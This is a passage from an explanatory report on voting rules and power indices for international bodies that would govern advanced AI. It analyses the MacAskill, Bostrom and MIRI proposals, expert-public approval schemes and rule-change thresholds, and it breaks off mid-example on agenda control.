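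Nuclear inspectors can also weigh the material a plant holds and compare the result with its records. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and for the most readily usable material it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month. A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Nuclear inspection is a closer analogy before a model is released, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could monitor. They would still need a separate standard for judging whether the finished model was safe.

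AI also differs from satellites in how much private companies control. In the 1960s, governments paid for much of the research on satellites, and the US government controlled all the American rockets that could launch them. Today private companies own most of the advanced AI chips and do most of the leading work. A vote among states would restrain those companies only if national governments turned it into law.

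The IMF, the Seabed Authority and Intelsat also decide on things that members can divide. The IMF can lend half of what a country asks for, the Seabed Authority can license one site and not another, and Intelsat could share out contracts and satellite capacity. A state that loses one vote can receive something in the next, which makes weighted and majority voting easier to accept.

Members of an AI body could share revenue or access to a system in the same way. Forethought argues that very large benefits would make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a lot. In the first example of three states, a payment of 6 to the state that expected to lose 5 would leave all three better off. But if that state feared a catastrophe, the payment would not reduce the danger, and there might be nobody left to compensate afterwards.

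## Weighted votes and the power they give

A state that fears being outvoted can ask for compensation, a veto or more votes than other members. But a member's voting power, meaning how often its vote can change the result, can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Several extra votes may add no power, or a single extra vote may add a lot, depending on the threshold and on how the other members' votes are divided.

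### Measuring voting power

Suppose three states hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The largest state can pass a motion with the support of either of the others. The two smaller states have only 50 votes between them, so they cannot pass one without the largest. The state with 1 vote therefore has as much influence as the state with 49.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote is decisive if every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely. With $n$ members, the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways. If $\eta_i$ is the number of those ways in which the motion passes with member $i$'s support and fails without it, the index is

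$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{2^{n-1}}.$$

The largest state's vote decides the result in three of the four possible combinations of the other two states' votes, all except when both vote no. The state with 49 votes and the smallest state each decide the result in only one case, when the largest state votes yes and the third state votes no.

The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took a different approach. In their index, members join a coalition one at a time, and every order is equally likely. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal:

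$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that loses without member $i$ and wins with it. Three states can join in six orders. The largest is pivotal in four of them, and each of the others in one.

| Votes held | Banzhaf: chance of being decisive | Banzhaf: share of total power | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 49 | 25% | 20% | 17% |
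| 1 | 25% | 20% | 17% |

If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, the smallest state loses all its power. The other two become equals, because a motion now needs both of them.

ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, has seven members. Forethought puts the European Union's weight at 45% of the votes and each other member's at about 10%. Under a simple majority, the EU would need only one partner to win, while the other six would all have to vote together to win without it. The EU's vote would decide the outcome in 62 of the 64 ways the other six could vote, or 97%, while any other member's vote would be decisive in only 3% of cases. By the Shapley-Shubik index, the EU would have 71% of the power. Where ITER's unanimity rule applies, all seven members have equal power.

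Neither index takes account of politics, so both treat an alliance between the United States and China as no less likely than one between the United States and Canada. They are therefore poor at predicting who will win, but useful for comparing draft rules before anyone knows how the members will behave.

### The square-root rule

If states vote on behalf of their citizens, founders may want every citizen to have the same influence, whichever country they live in. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that votes in proportion to population would give citizens of large countries too much influence.

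A citizen influences the international vote in two steps. She must first be decisive at home, and her country must then be decisive in the international body. If her $N$ fellow citizens each vote yes or no as if by tossing a coin, the chance that they split evenly and leave the decision to her is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}.$$

A person's chance of casting the deciding vote in a national ballot is 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million people and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many people, but each of them is only ten times less likely to be decisive. It therefore needs ten times the voting power of the smaller country to give its people equal influence. Penrose's square-root rule makes a country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population for this reason.

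The rule applies to power, not directly to votes. Suppose three countries have 100 million, 25 million and 4 million people, and so receive 10, 5 and 2 votes. Under a simple majority, nine votes carry a motion, so the largest country decides everything. No threshold would give three members powers in the ratio 10 to 5 to 2. Power usually follows votes much more closely in a body with many members, none of them dominant.

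The coin-tossing assumption is a bigger problem. People in one country read the same news and often have the same economic interests, so they tend to vote alike. If the national share in favour of a motion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the chance of an even split is about $1/N$. The country of 100 million then needs 100 times the power of the country of one million, which brings back weights proportional to population. A release that would make one country rich and put another at risk could easily divide opinion by country, so I would not rely on the square-root rule for such decisions. Both rules also assume that a government votes as most of its citizens wish.

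### "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international project to build AGI in which votes would be allocated according to investment, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He gives the project the working name "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. The note is unfinished and he expects its specifics to be wrong, but he wanted to be concrete enough for others to find the faults.

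The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to producing advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

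| Who receives the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has agreed not to train frontier models itself. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among such countries, and the other half by population. Companies and individuals could buy equity but would get no votes.

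Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. The United States would have a majority by itself, so on either index it would hold all the power over these decisions. Some of these decisions could be important. For example, a member would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations outside the project, and such approvals are not on the list of major decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the United States license an American company and refuse a Dutch one.

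The major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company builds it and what limits to place on its values. They also include enforcement and amendments to the treaty. According to the proposal's summary, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

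MacAskill gives feasibility and speed as reasons for the American majority. The United States leads in AI and would probably dominate without an international project, so he doubts that it would accept less than a majority. One country can also decide faster than nine. The two-thirds rule is meant to place "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important questions.

### Does the two-thirds rule constrain the United States?

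How much support the United States would need from other countries depends on which equity carries votes. The last column of the table gives that support in percentage points of equity. The figures are this report's calculations from the shares MacAskill published.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Extra equity needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
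| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| All except half of the 23% | 58.8% | 7 points |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | None |

If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than two thirds. Without votes from other countries, the United States would therefore need almost every other founder to vote with it to reach two thirds.

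If companies buy the whole 23%, those shares carry no votes, and the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points. That is 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. It would also have enough if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points. The same would probably be true on the first day, because the organisation would sell this equity in stages and nobody could vote the unsold shares. The United States could then amend the treaty before any new investor arrived.

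It is unclear whether the reserved 10% of equity carries votes. Forethought says that votes follow equity and that only countries vote, which suggests that countries in good standing would have votes. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of these countries would not be members. The board would also include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. Very few countries could reach 1% through the reserved equity, because even India and China would get only about 1% each.

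The requirement for the founders' agreement would settle most of these doubts. Six of the nine founders would have to agree however the other equity was divided, so the United States would need at least five partners, and any four of the other founders could block it.

The power indices show how much this condition matters. Suppose that all the equity carries votes, the other founders act as one bloc with 15%, and all remaining countries act as another with 33%. The United States can pass a major decision with either bloc, and the two blocs cannot pass anything without it. This is the same structure as in the body with 50, 49 and 1 votes, so the blocs have equal power, although one has more than twice as many votes as the other.

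Suppose that the eight founders hold equal shares and vote separately, while the remaining countries still vote together. Without the founders' condition, a founder such as Canada is decisive in one of 512 cases, the one in which the United States and the seven other founders vote yes and the remaining countries vote no. With the condition, Canada is decisive in 36 of 512 cases, or 7%. The founders' condition, the one requirement that the draft treaty leaves out, would therefore make each of the smaller founders 36 times as likely to be decisive.

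It would also fit the reasons for including these founders. The Netherlands is on the list because the most advanced chips cannot be made without Dutch machines, and Forethought suggests that such countries could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States went ahead alone. A 2% investment would be a poor measure of that leverage.

A second repair would be to require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points, even on the first day. But if companies bought the whole 23%, countries other than the United States would have only 25 points between them, and more than 10.3 points of opposition would block any major decision. That could be acceptable for releasing a model's weights, but it would make a decision to enforce the rules against a violator too easy to block.

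### Votes for sale

A governing body could also let anyone buy votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes something close to this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more ordinary corporations would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments anywhere in the world. A host government, probably the American one, would regulate the corporations. Bostrom considers this close to the present arrangement and argues that it needs no treaty, no new institution and little public money.

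Votes need not be proportional to investment. For illustration, he suggests three classes of share, A, B and C, with an equal claim on profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, respectively. Anyone could buy class A. The company could restrict classes B and C to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and allocate class C to key parties as founders' shares.

Those numbers would greatly concentrate control. If 94% of the shares were class A, 5% class B and 1% class C, the holders of class C would have 87% of the votes. If a group held just over 0.1% of the company in class C shares and all other shares were class A, it could outvote everyone else. Bostrom also suggests a possible limit of 20% on the shares that people and institutions from any single foreign country could hold. But if a country's investors held 20% of the company, all in class A, they would have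 less than 2% of the votes in the first example. Ideally, he would also like voting rights to be widely distributed, but that would depend almost entirely on who received the class C shares.

Even with one vote per share, large investors can have much more power than their share of the votes. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in large American companies. If they voted as a bloc and a very large number of small shareholders held the rest, the bloc would have a third of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and nearly all of it by the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index assumes that small shareholders vote as if by tossing coins, so their votes almost cancel out and the bloc's 25% easily decides the result. Bostrom compares these managers with elected representatives, to whom many people delegate their influence. The comparison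 is only partly convincing, because most people choose a fund for its fees and returns and don't know how it votes.

Shareholders would not have the final say in any case. In a comment on a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes a "dual veto": a system would need the approval of both the company and the host government. A state-run project would need only the government's. The government's veto is a safeguard against a reckless release, and it would work best if the company and the government judged the system separately. But only one country would hold it, and foreign shareholders could not override it if the US government blocked a safe system. A government could obtain a similar veto inside the company through a "golden share", a single share whose owner can block certain decisions however many votes other shareholders have.

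Bostrom also argues that a shareholder's vote is legally safer than a state's vote under a treaty. Britain helped the United States develop the atomic bomb under agreements that promised continued cooperation after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. A later American statute can override even a ratified treaty. By contrast, the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation if the government takes property, including foreigners' shares. This protects investors' money better than their influence, because if the government seized the company and paid a fair price, foreign shareholders would still lose their say over superintelligence.

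### Two vetoes or fifteen equal votes

MacAskill and Bostrom are both designing ways to build AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Its draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires monitoring of those above $10^{22}$.

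An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A proposal would pass only by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits. The council could invite other states to take part in its debates, but not to vote. On the Banzhaf index, each of the two members would be decisive half the time, and every other party to the agreement would have no power.

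Unanimity suits the central purpose because the default is a ban, and neither country could raise the limit on training without the other's agreement. It works less well for challenge inspections (inspections of a suspected violation), which the council would approve. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that the council would act by unanimous consensus, so a member could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, including by satellite and other intelligence methods, which require no vote.

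The draft also lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This sensibly combines speed with consent, but the draft does not clearly exempt emergency changes from the members' general veto. If the veto applies, the country that a new limit was meant to restrain could cancel it on the first day.

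*Article III*, another draft, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council in which nobody would have a veto. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leading figures at MIRI. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other ten members would be elected by region. Each member would have one vote. Appointing or recalling the agency's head would need a two-thirds vote, and all other decisions, including those on inspections, would need a majority. The council would try to agree on matters of substance by consensus, but would vote if it had not reached consensus after 24 hours.

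Under this draft, the other members could order an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection. With all 15 members present, each would be decisive 21% of the time, so the United States' voting power would be less than half what it is on the two-member council. The draft sets the quorum at two thirds, or ten members. If only ten attended and all of them voted, six could change the limits on training.

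The table compares the provisions for a major decision.

| Design | Who votes | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelsat for AGI", summary | Countries, by equity | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States |
| "Intelsat for AGI", draft treaty | Countries, by equity | Two thirds of votes | The United States |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders elect a board, by class of share | The company's approval and no government ban | The host government |
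| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China | Consensus | Either of them |
| Draft on the book's website | 15 states, one vote each | A majority | Nobody |

The 15-member council is by far the fairest of these to other states, which also makes it the one the two leading powers are least likely to join. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement is viable without both powers and that fewer members can change the rules faster. They leave open which other states might negotiate a seat. But under the same rule, each new seat would bring another veto, so any member of a five-member council could stop an inspection.

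The campaign group ControlAI puts a similar ban first in its plan, *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase would build international institutions that do not collapse because of geopolitical rivalry or secret AI development. Those two dangers call for different voting rules. A veto gives a great power less reason to leave, while a majority vote on inspections makes AI development harder to hide. A body could reasonably keep consensus for raising the limits and let a majority order inspections.

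### The people without shares

The nine founding countries of "Intelsat for AGI" would hold 67% of the equity but have only about 9% of the world's people. Most other countries would receive only the reserved 10% between them without paying. Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. MacAskill argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, because the alternative is a single country making all the decisions.

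Bostrom makes a similar reply about people too poor to buy shares. He agrees that they would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less in a project run by the US government or in a privately held American company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96.

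That comparison is fair for money, but it does not establish much about control. Bostrom's figure for shares measures ownership, and under his three classes of share, votes could be far more concentrated than ownership. The conclusion also depends on which alternative is compared with open investment. If the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries had equal influence over a joint project and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.91, no worse than open investment.

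Counting votes instead of power can also make a design look fairer than it is. Suppose the reserved 10% of "Intelsat for AGI" carries votes and goes entirely to countries outside the founding group, and the 23% is still unsold. Half of that 10% is divided equally among countries, which favours the citizens of small ones. Even so, if each country's votes are spread evenly over its citizens, the coefficient is roughly 0.85, better than either of Bostrom's. But under the draft treaty the United States could pass every decision alone, so the coefficient measured by voting power would be 0.96, the same as for a purely American project.

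One of Bostrom's readers objected that his model would give a great deal of influence or money to the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in this reader's view had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, and that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily. Taxes would reduce the investors' wealth but not their voting power. Another commenter addressed the problem more directly, proposing to dilute the early shareholders' stakes heavily so that a few of them could not dominate the voting. Dilution would also make the companies less willing to take part, and their willingness is one of the model's main attractions.

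Votes could instead depend partly on population. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, part of a campaign for an open treaty-making assembly, expects votes there to be weighted at first by population and GDP. It opposes giving states equal weights at the start because they are so unequal in power and because three billion people cannot read or lack internet access. If the two factors counted equally, the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its GDP, would have about 15% of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds majority alone.

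The choice of weights would matter almost as much among MacAskill's nine founders. The United States would have 78% of their votes by equity, about 45% by population and about 25% by the square root of population. A simple majority would need American support only if votes were weighted by equity. The United States therefore has most reason to refuse the more representative weights. The founders could make those weights easier to accept by using equity for budgets and contracts and population for decisions that put everyone at risk. They could also give the United States a separate veto over releases but not over pauses.

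## Dividing decisions between bodies and changing the rules

Using one set of votes for budgets and another for dangers divides decisions by subject. A more common proposal divides them by competence: experts settle questions of fact and the public settles questions of value. This division seems to suit decisions about whether to release a system. An assembly could set the highest chance of catastrophe that people should accept, which is a question of value, and a panel could estimate the system's actual chance of causing one, which is a question of fact. The release would go ahead if the estimate fell below the limit.

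### Where facts and values mix

Suppose the assembly limits the chance of catastrophe from a release to 0.01%, and five experts estimate that chance at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.1% and 1%. The median is 0.005%, which is within the limit. The mean is 0.22%, 22 times the limit. The mean is the better guide if each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 1% is enough to put the overall risk above the limit. The median is more reliable if an expert might exaggerate. The assembly's limit does not specify which to use, and in this case the choice determines whether the release is allowed.

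A sensible limit also depends on facts. Let $B$ be the number of lives a system would save if all went well, $L$ the number a catastrophe would take, and $p$ the chance of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, release does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)B>pL,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a system that would save 1,000 lives is worth releasing at a risk of up to about 0.1%, but one that would save ten is worth releasing only at a risk of up to about 0.001%. A single limit of 0.01% is too strict for the first system and too lax for the second. The assembly could instead set the minimum ratio of expected benefit to expected harm and leave the experts to estimate both. Members who think the end of a society is worse than the sum of its deaths would want the assembly to decide more than this ratio.

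The experts' own values can also affect their estimates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two people rate an AI system's answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her true rating, but the median stays at 6. If each person wants only to bring the result closer to their true rating, honesty is the best strategy under the median.

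An expert on a release panel may instead want a stricter limit than the one the assembly set. Suppose the limit is 0.01%, and the expert who believes the risk is 0.005% thinks the limit should have been 0.001%. That expert can block the release by reporting 0.02%, which moves the median above the limit. The assembly could make this harder by keeping its limit secret until the experts have reported, though they might be able to guess it after a few releases.

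### A different vote for each stage

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) divides decisions by stage of development and matches each stage to a kind of collective choice that theorists already study.

| Stage | What people decide | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which measures a finished system must satisfy, and at what level | A vote with several winners for the measures, medians for the levels |
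| Training data | The mix of sources, and what to leave out | A division into shares, with approval ballots on types of data |
| Labelling | How to describe each training example | A vote that seeks the true answer, or a record of how opinion divides |
| Design | Which architecture to use, given its costs and transparency | A vote with one winner, or a veto on unacceptable designs |
| Values | Which principles the model should follow | A vote with several winners |
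| Deployment | Whether the finished system met the required levels | A further vote if the results are unclear |

A governing body would decide twice, first on the standard a system must meet and then on whether the system met it. If the body set the standard before development began, a company would find it harder to argue for a lower one after spending billions on a system that fell short.

Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measures and their levels together. Taking a separate median for each measure can rule out every system, even when every member would accept some risk. Suppose three members would each accept a total risk of 3 in 10,000, but one only from cyberattacks, one only from weapons and one only from loss of control. The median limit for each danger is then zero, so no system could pass.

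Supporters of expert control worry that the public will vote on things it does not understand, while Bachmann and colleagues worry that developers will cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion altogether. They want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group gets at each stage. That would stop experts from classifying every awkward question as technical. But somebody would still have to choose the council, and the paper proposes a framework without testing it.

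### The vote inside the training

Even if the public decides what a model should value, the training method can change the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the first model to earn high scores. Combining many people's comparisons into one score amounts to a vote. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard methods implicitly use the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that developers often adopt a voting rule this way without intending to.

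Adding a near-duplicate option can change the winner of a Borda count, and near-duplicates are common among a chatbot's possible answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a cautious answer to a frank one, so the cautious answer wins. The developer then adds a slightly worse copy of the frank answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The frank answer now wins by 140 points to 120, although nobody has changed their mind.

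Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury rank the answers to each prompt and combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training. A public body could then choose the rule, and auditors could check that the developer had used it. They leave open whether more experienced evaluators' rankings should carry more weight. Separating facts from values may partly answer this. A doctor's view should carry more weight on whether a medical answer is accurate, but not on whether the model should discuss assisted dying.

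Developers can also train a model on a written constitution, but someone must decide whose principles to include and which prevail when two conflict. People who disagree deeply could have separate models, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that AI systems with different goals might conflict. That danger would be far greater with superintelligent systems.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a useful check on any of these methods. Testers compare the model's answers with and without the public's input. If most people prefer the answers given without it, the process has failed them.

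### Two approvals for one release

Founders could instead require both bodies to approve each release, a form of concurrent majority. Suppose an expert panel approves 98% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, about the same rates as nine judges voting by simple majority in the earlier example. An assembly approves 90% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, both approve $0.98\times0.90$, or 88%, of safe systems and $0.10\times0.50$, or 5%, of unsafe ones.

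This halves the number of unsafe releases, but requiring one more expert vote would do better. With a threshold of six votes, the nine experts alone approve 91% of safe systems and 2.5% of unsafe ones. The two bodies' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the assembly would learn most of what it knew from experts. If the assembly approved every unsafe system that the panel approved, 10% of unsafe systems would still be released.

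The assembly is more useful when the panel is corrupt. The table gives the share of unsafe systems that pass if some of the nine experts approve everything, while the other experts and the assembly judge honestly and independently.

| Experts who approve everything | Six expert votes needed | Five expert votes and the assembly needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5% |
| Two | 13% | 18% |
| Four | 47% | 42% |
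| Six | 100% | 50% |

A higher expert threshold therefore protects better against honest mistakes and a few biased members, while a second body protects better against capture of nearly half the panel. An assembly might also refuse a system it knew to be safe, for example because the system would put millions of people out of work. The calculation counts such a refusal as an error, but it may be the kind of judgement the founders wanted the public to make.

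### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for two approvals of roughly this kind. It supports a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Its supporters include scientists and other public figures, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

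The statement sets a clear default but leaves almost everything else about the decision open. It does not specify which scientists count. Suppose 95% of 1,000 company researchers think development would be safe, and 60% of 1,000 university researchers agree. If consensus requires 90% agreement, the company researchers have reached it, but the two groups together, at 77.5%, have not. The statement also does not specify whether the public means one country or the whole world, how large a share counts as "strong", or whether a poll would be enough.

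The word "safely" again combines a question of fact with a question of values. Scientists may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether that is safe. Unless somebody else sets the acceptable risk, the scientific condition covers both how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. The wording also makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. It does not specify who declares that they have been met, or provide for restoring the ban if the consensus later breaks down.

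*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this vagueness. Ball argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", and feared that enforcing it would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. He also could not see how research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved the technology safe. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

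Tegmark's reply is a good defence of a petition, whose purpose is to show that many people share a concern. thezvi's post cites the institute's polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. But a governing body that adopted the two conditions would need to set numerical thresholds, just as a law against child labour needs to specify an age. A reader of the same post complained that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Whether that is true depends on the threshold, since many technologies might have met one of 55% but perhaps none would have met one of 95%.

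### Choosing how to choose

Prasad argues that improving procedures at the highest level affects every decision below it. He uses a four-stage sequence from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, together with approval voting, to decide what belongs at each level. In Rawls's version, people first agree on principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They then write a constitution, pass laws under it, and apply those laws to particular cases, learning more about their circumstances at each stage.

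As Gabriel describes Prasad's proposal, people could delegate the rules by which an AI system pursues its lower-level goals, but the "constitution" that sets its fundamental goals needs stronger endorsement. A governing body might start from the principle that nobody may expose others to an irreversible danger without their consent. Its constitution would set the membership and the threshold for release, ordinary rules would set the tests, and the body would decide about a particular system last.

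The sequence also suggests choosing the threshold before anyone knows whose system it will affect. If a company's system is waiting for release, its home country will want a threshold that lets it through. The body could delay any change to its rules for two years, so that members voting on the change may not know who will benefit. This would only roughly imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance, since the countries with the most chips today have a good idea of who will be ahead in two years.

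In 2004 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson defined a voting rule as self-stable if, under that rule, no proposal to replace it would pass. Suppose five of nine members want a release to require seven votes, and the other four want it to require five. If five votes are enough for any decision, the five members can raise the threshold to seven, so the five-vote rule is not self-stable. The seven-vote rule is self-stable, because replacing it would take seven votes and only four members would vote to do so.

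Now suppose only three members want seven votes and six want five. If the body starts with the seven-vote rule, the six are one vote short of changing it. If it starts with the five-vote rule, that rule also stays, because only three members want to change it. Both rules are self-stable, so whichever one the founders choose will last. A self-stable rule may survive only because it is hard to change, as the seven-vote rule would here even though two thirds of the members oppose it.

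Many constitutions set a separate threshold for amendments. If it is too low, members can use an amendment to get around the other thresholds. If a release needs seven votes but an amendment needs five, five members can lower the release threshold to five and then approve the release. MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" avoids this by requiring two thirds of the votes both for amendments and for deploying a model. A cautious body could require seven votes to lower the release threshold and only five to raise it. But five members could then raise the threshold permanently during a brief scare, so the rules could make any increase lapse after two years unless the members renewed it.

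### Deadlines and rising thresholds

Founders who expect to make mistakes can commit to renegotiating the rules later. The interim agreement that created Intelsat in 1964 required the United States to convene talks on permanent rules, and required those rules to protect members' investments and give every party a say. The talks began in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American share of the votes and took management of the system away from an American company.

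The United States accepted this because it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. According to Forethought, everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise new talks and more power to ignore that promise when the talks were due.

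MacAskill's draft, which Forethought published, is also an interim treaty. Permanent arrangements must follow within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft does not list appointing this committee as a major decision, so the United States could apparently choose its members alone and influence when the five years began. If talks on the permanent arrangements took as long as Intelsat's, they would have to start within a year of AGI to meet the five-year deadline. The draft has no fallback if the talks fail.

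A sunset clause provides a fallback by making a rule expire on a set date unless the body renews it. A ban that must be renewed every year, with a 90% chance each time, has only a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. For a dangerous technology, it would be safer to make permission to operate a system expire instead, so that a deadlock would restore the restriction.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. According to the company's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required share would rise as the trust gained power. The rising threshold makes it easier to correct mistakes early on and harder for shareholders to interfere later.

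Shareholders can rewrite this arrangement, even though the trust exists to limit their influence. If the threshold were 80%, ten investors with 8% each could do it. If an international body copied the rising threshold, its rules would be easiest to change in its first years, which might be when someone built superintelligence.

### Bad rules that last and good rules that fall

Suppose nine members vote every year on whether to replace their voting rule. Each votes to replace a bad rule with probability 0.7 and a good one with probability 0.3, independently each time. If five votes are enough, the body will almost certainly replace a bad rule within ten years, but it also has a 65% chance of replacing a good one. If it needs seven votes, the chance of replacing a good rule falls to 4%, while the chance of replacing a bad one is still 99.8%. People who want to capture the body need to win only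 one of these votes, so a high threshold matters more when votes are frequent.

The result changes if some members profit from the bad rule. If three of the nine always defend it, the other six can never reach the seven votes needed to replace it. With a five-vote threshold, those six have a 42% chance of replacing it each year. A supermajority requirement therefore protects a bad rule best when a minority large enough to block changes benefits from it, as with the American veto over changes to the IMF's quotas.

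People who do not benefit from the current rules could review them. Every five years, an assembly drawn by lot could propose changes, which the body's members could adopt by simple majority. Only changes that weaken a limit on irreversible acts would need seven votes, because the body can later relax a limit that is too strict but cannot undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

The values a model follows should probably be easier to amend than those limits. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. A two-thirds rule adopted in 1800 to protect the moral views of the day would have protected slavery.

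## Agenda control, manipulation and obedience to the vote

A chair can decide some results by choosing the order of votes, without changing any rule. In the earlier cycle among three equal blocs, for every option there is another that two thirds of the delegates prefer. The chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. If delegates vote for the option they prefer in each round, the third option always wins.

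| The chair wants | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Restricted release beats hold | Full release beats restricted release |
| Restricted release | Hold beats full release | Restricted release beats hold |
| Hold | Full release beats restricted release | Hold beats full release |

Delegates who know the order of votes can plan ahead. In the first row, full release would beat restricted release in the second round but lose to hold. The two thirds who prefer hold to full release should therefore vote for hold in the first round. But a chair who expects this can choose a different order and still get full release.

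### McKelvey's theorem

The chair's power can grow when options differ in more than one way. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) represented options as points in a space of two or more dimensions, where each member prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Unless some point beats or ties every other, which is very rare, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can then obtain any result if members vote sincerely.

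For example, three members might judge release plans on two scales from 0 to 10, one for how many of the system's abilities to switch on and one for how many customers to admit. Ann wants (2, 2), Ben wants (8, 2) and Carla wants (5, 8). The current plan is (5, 5).

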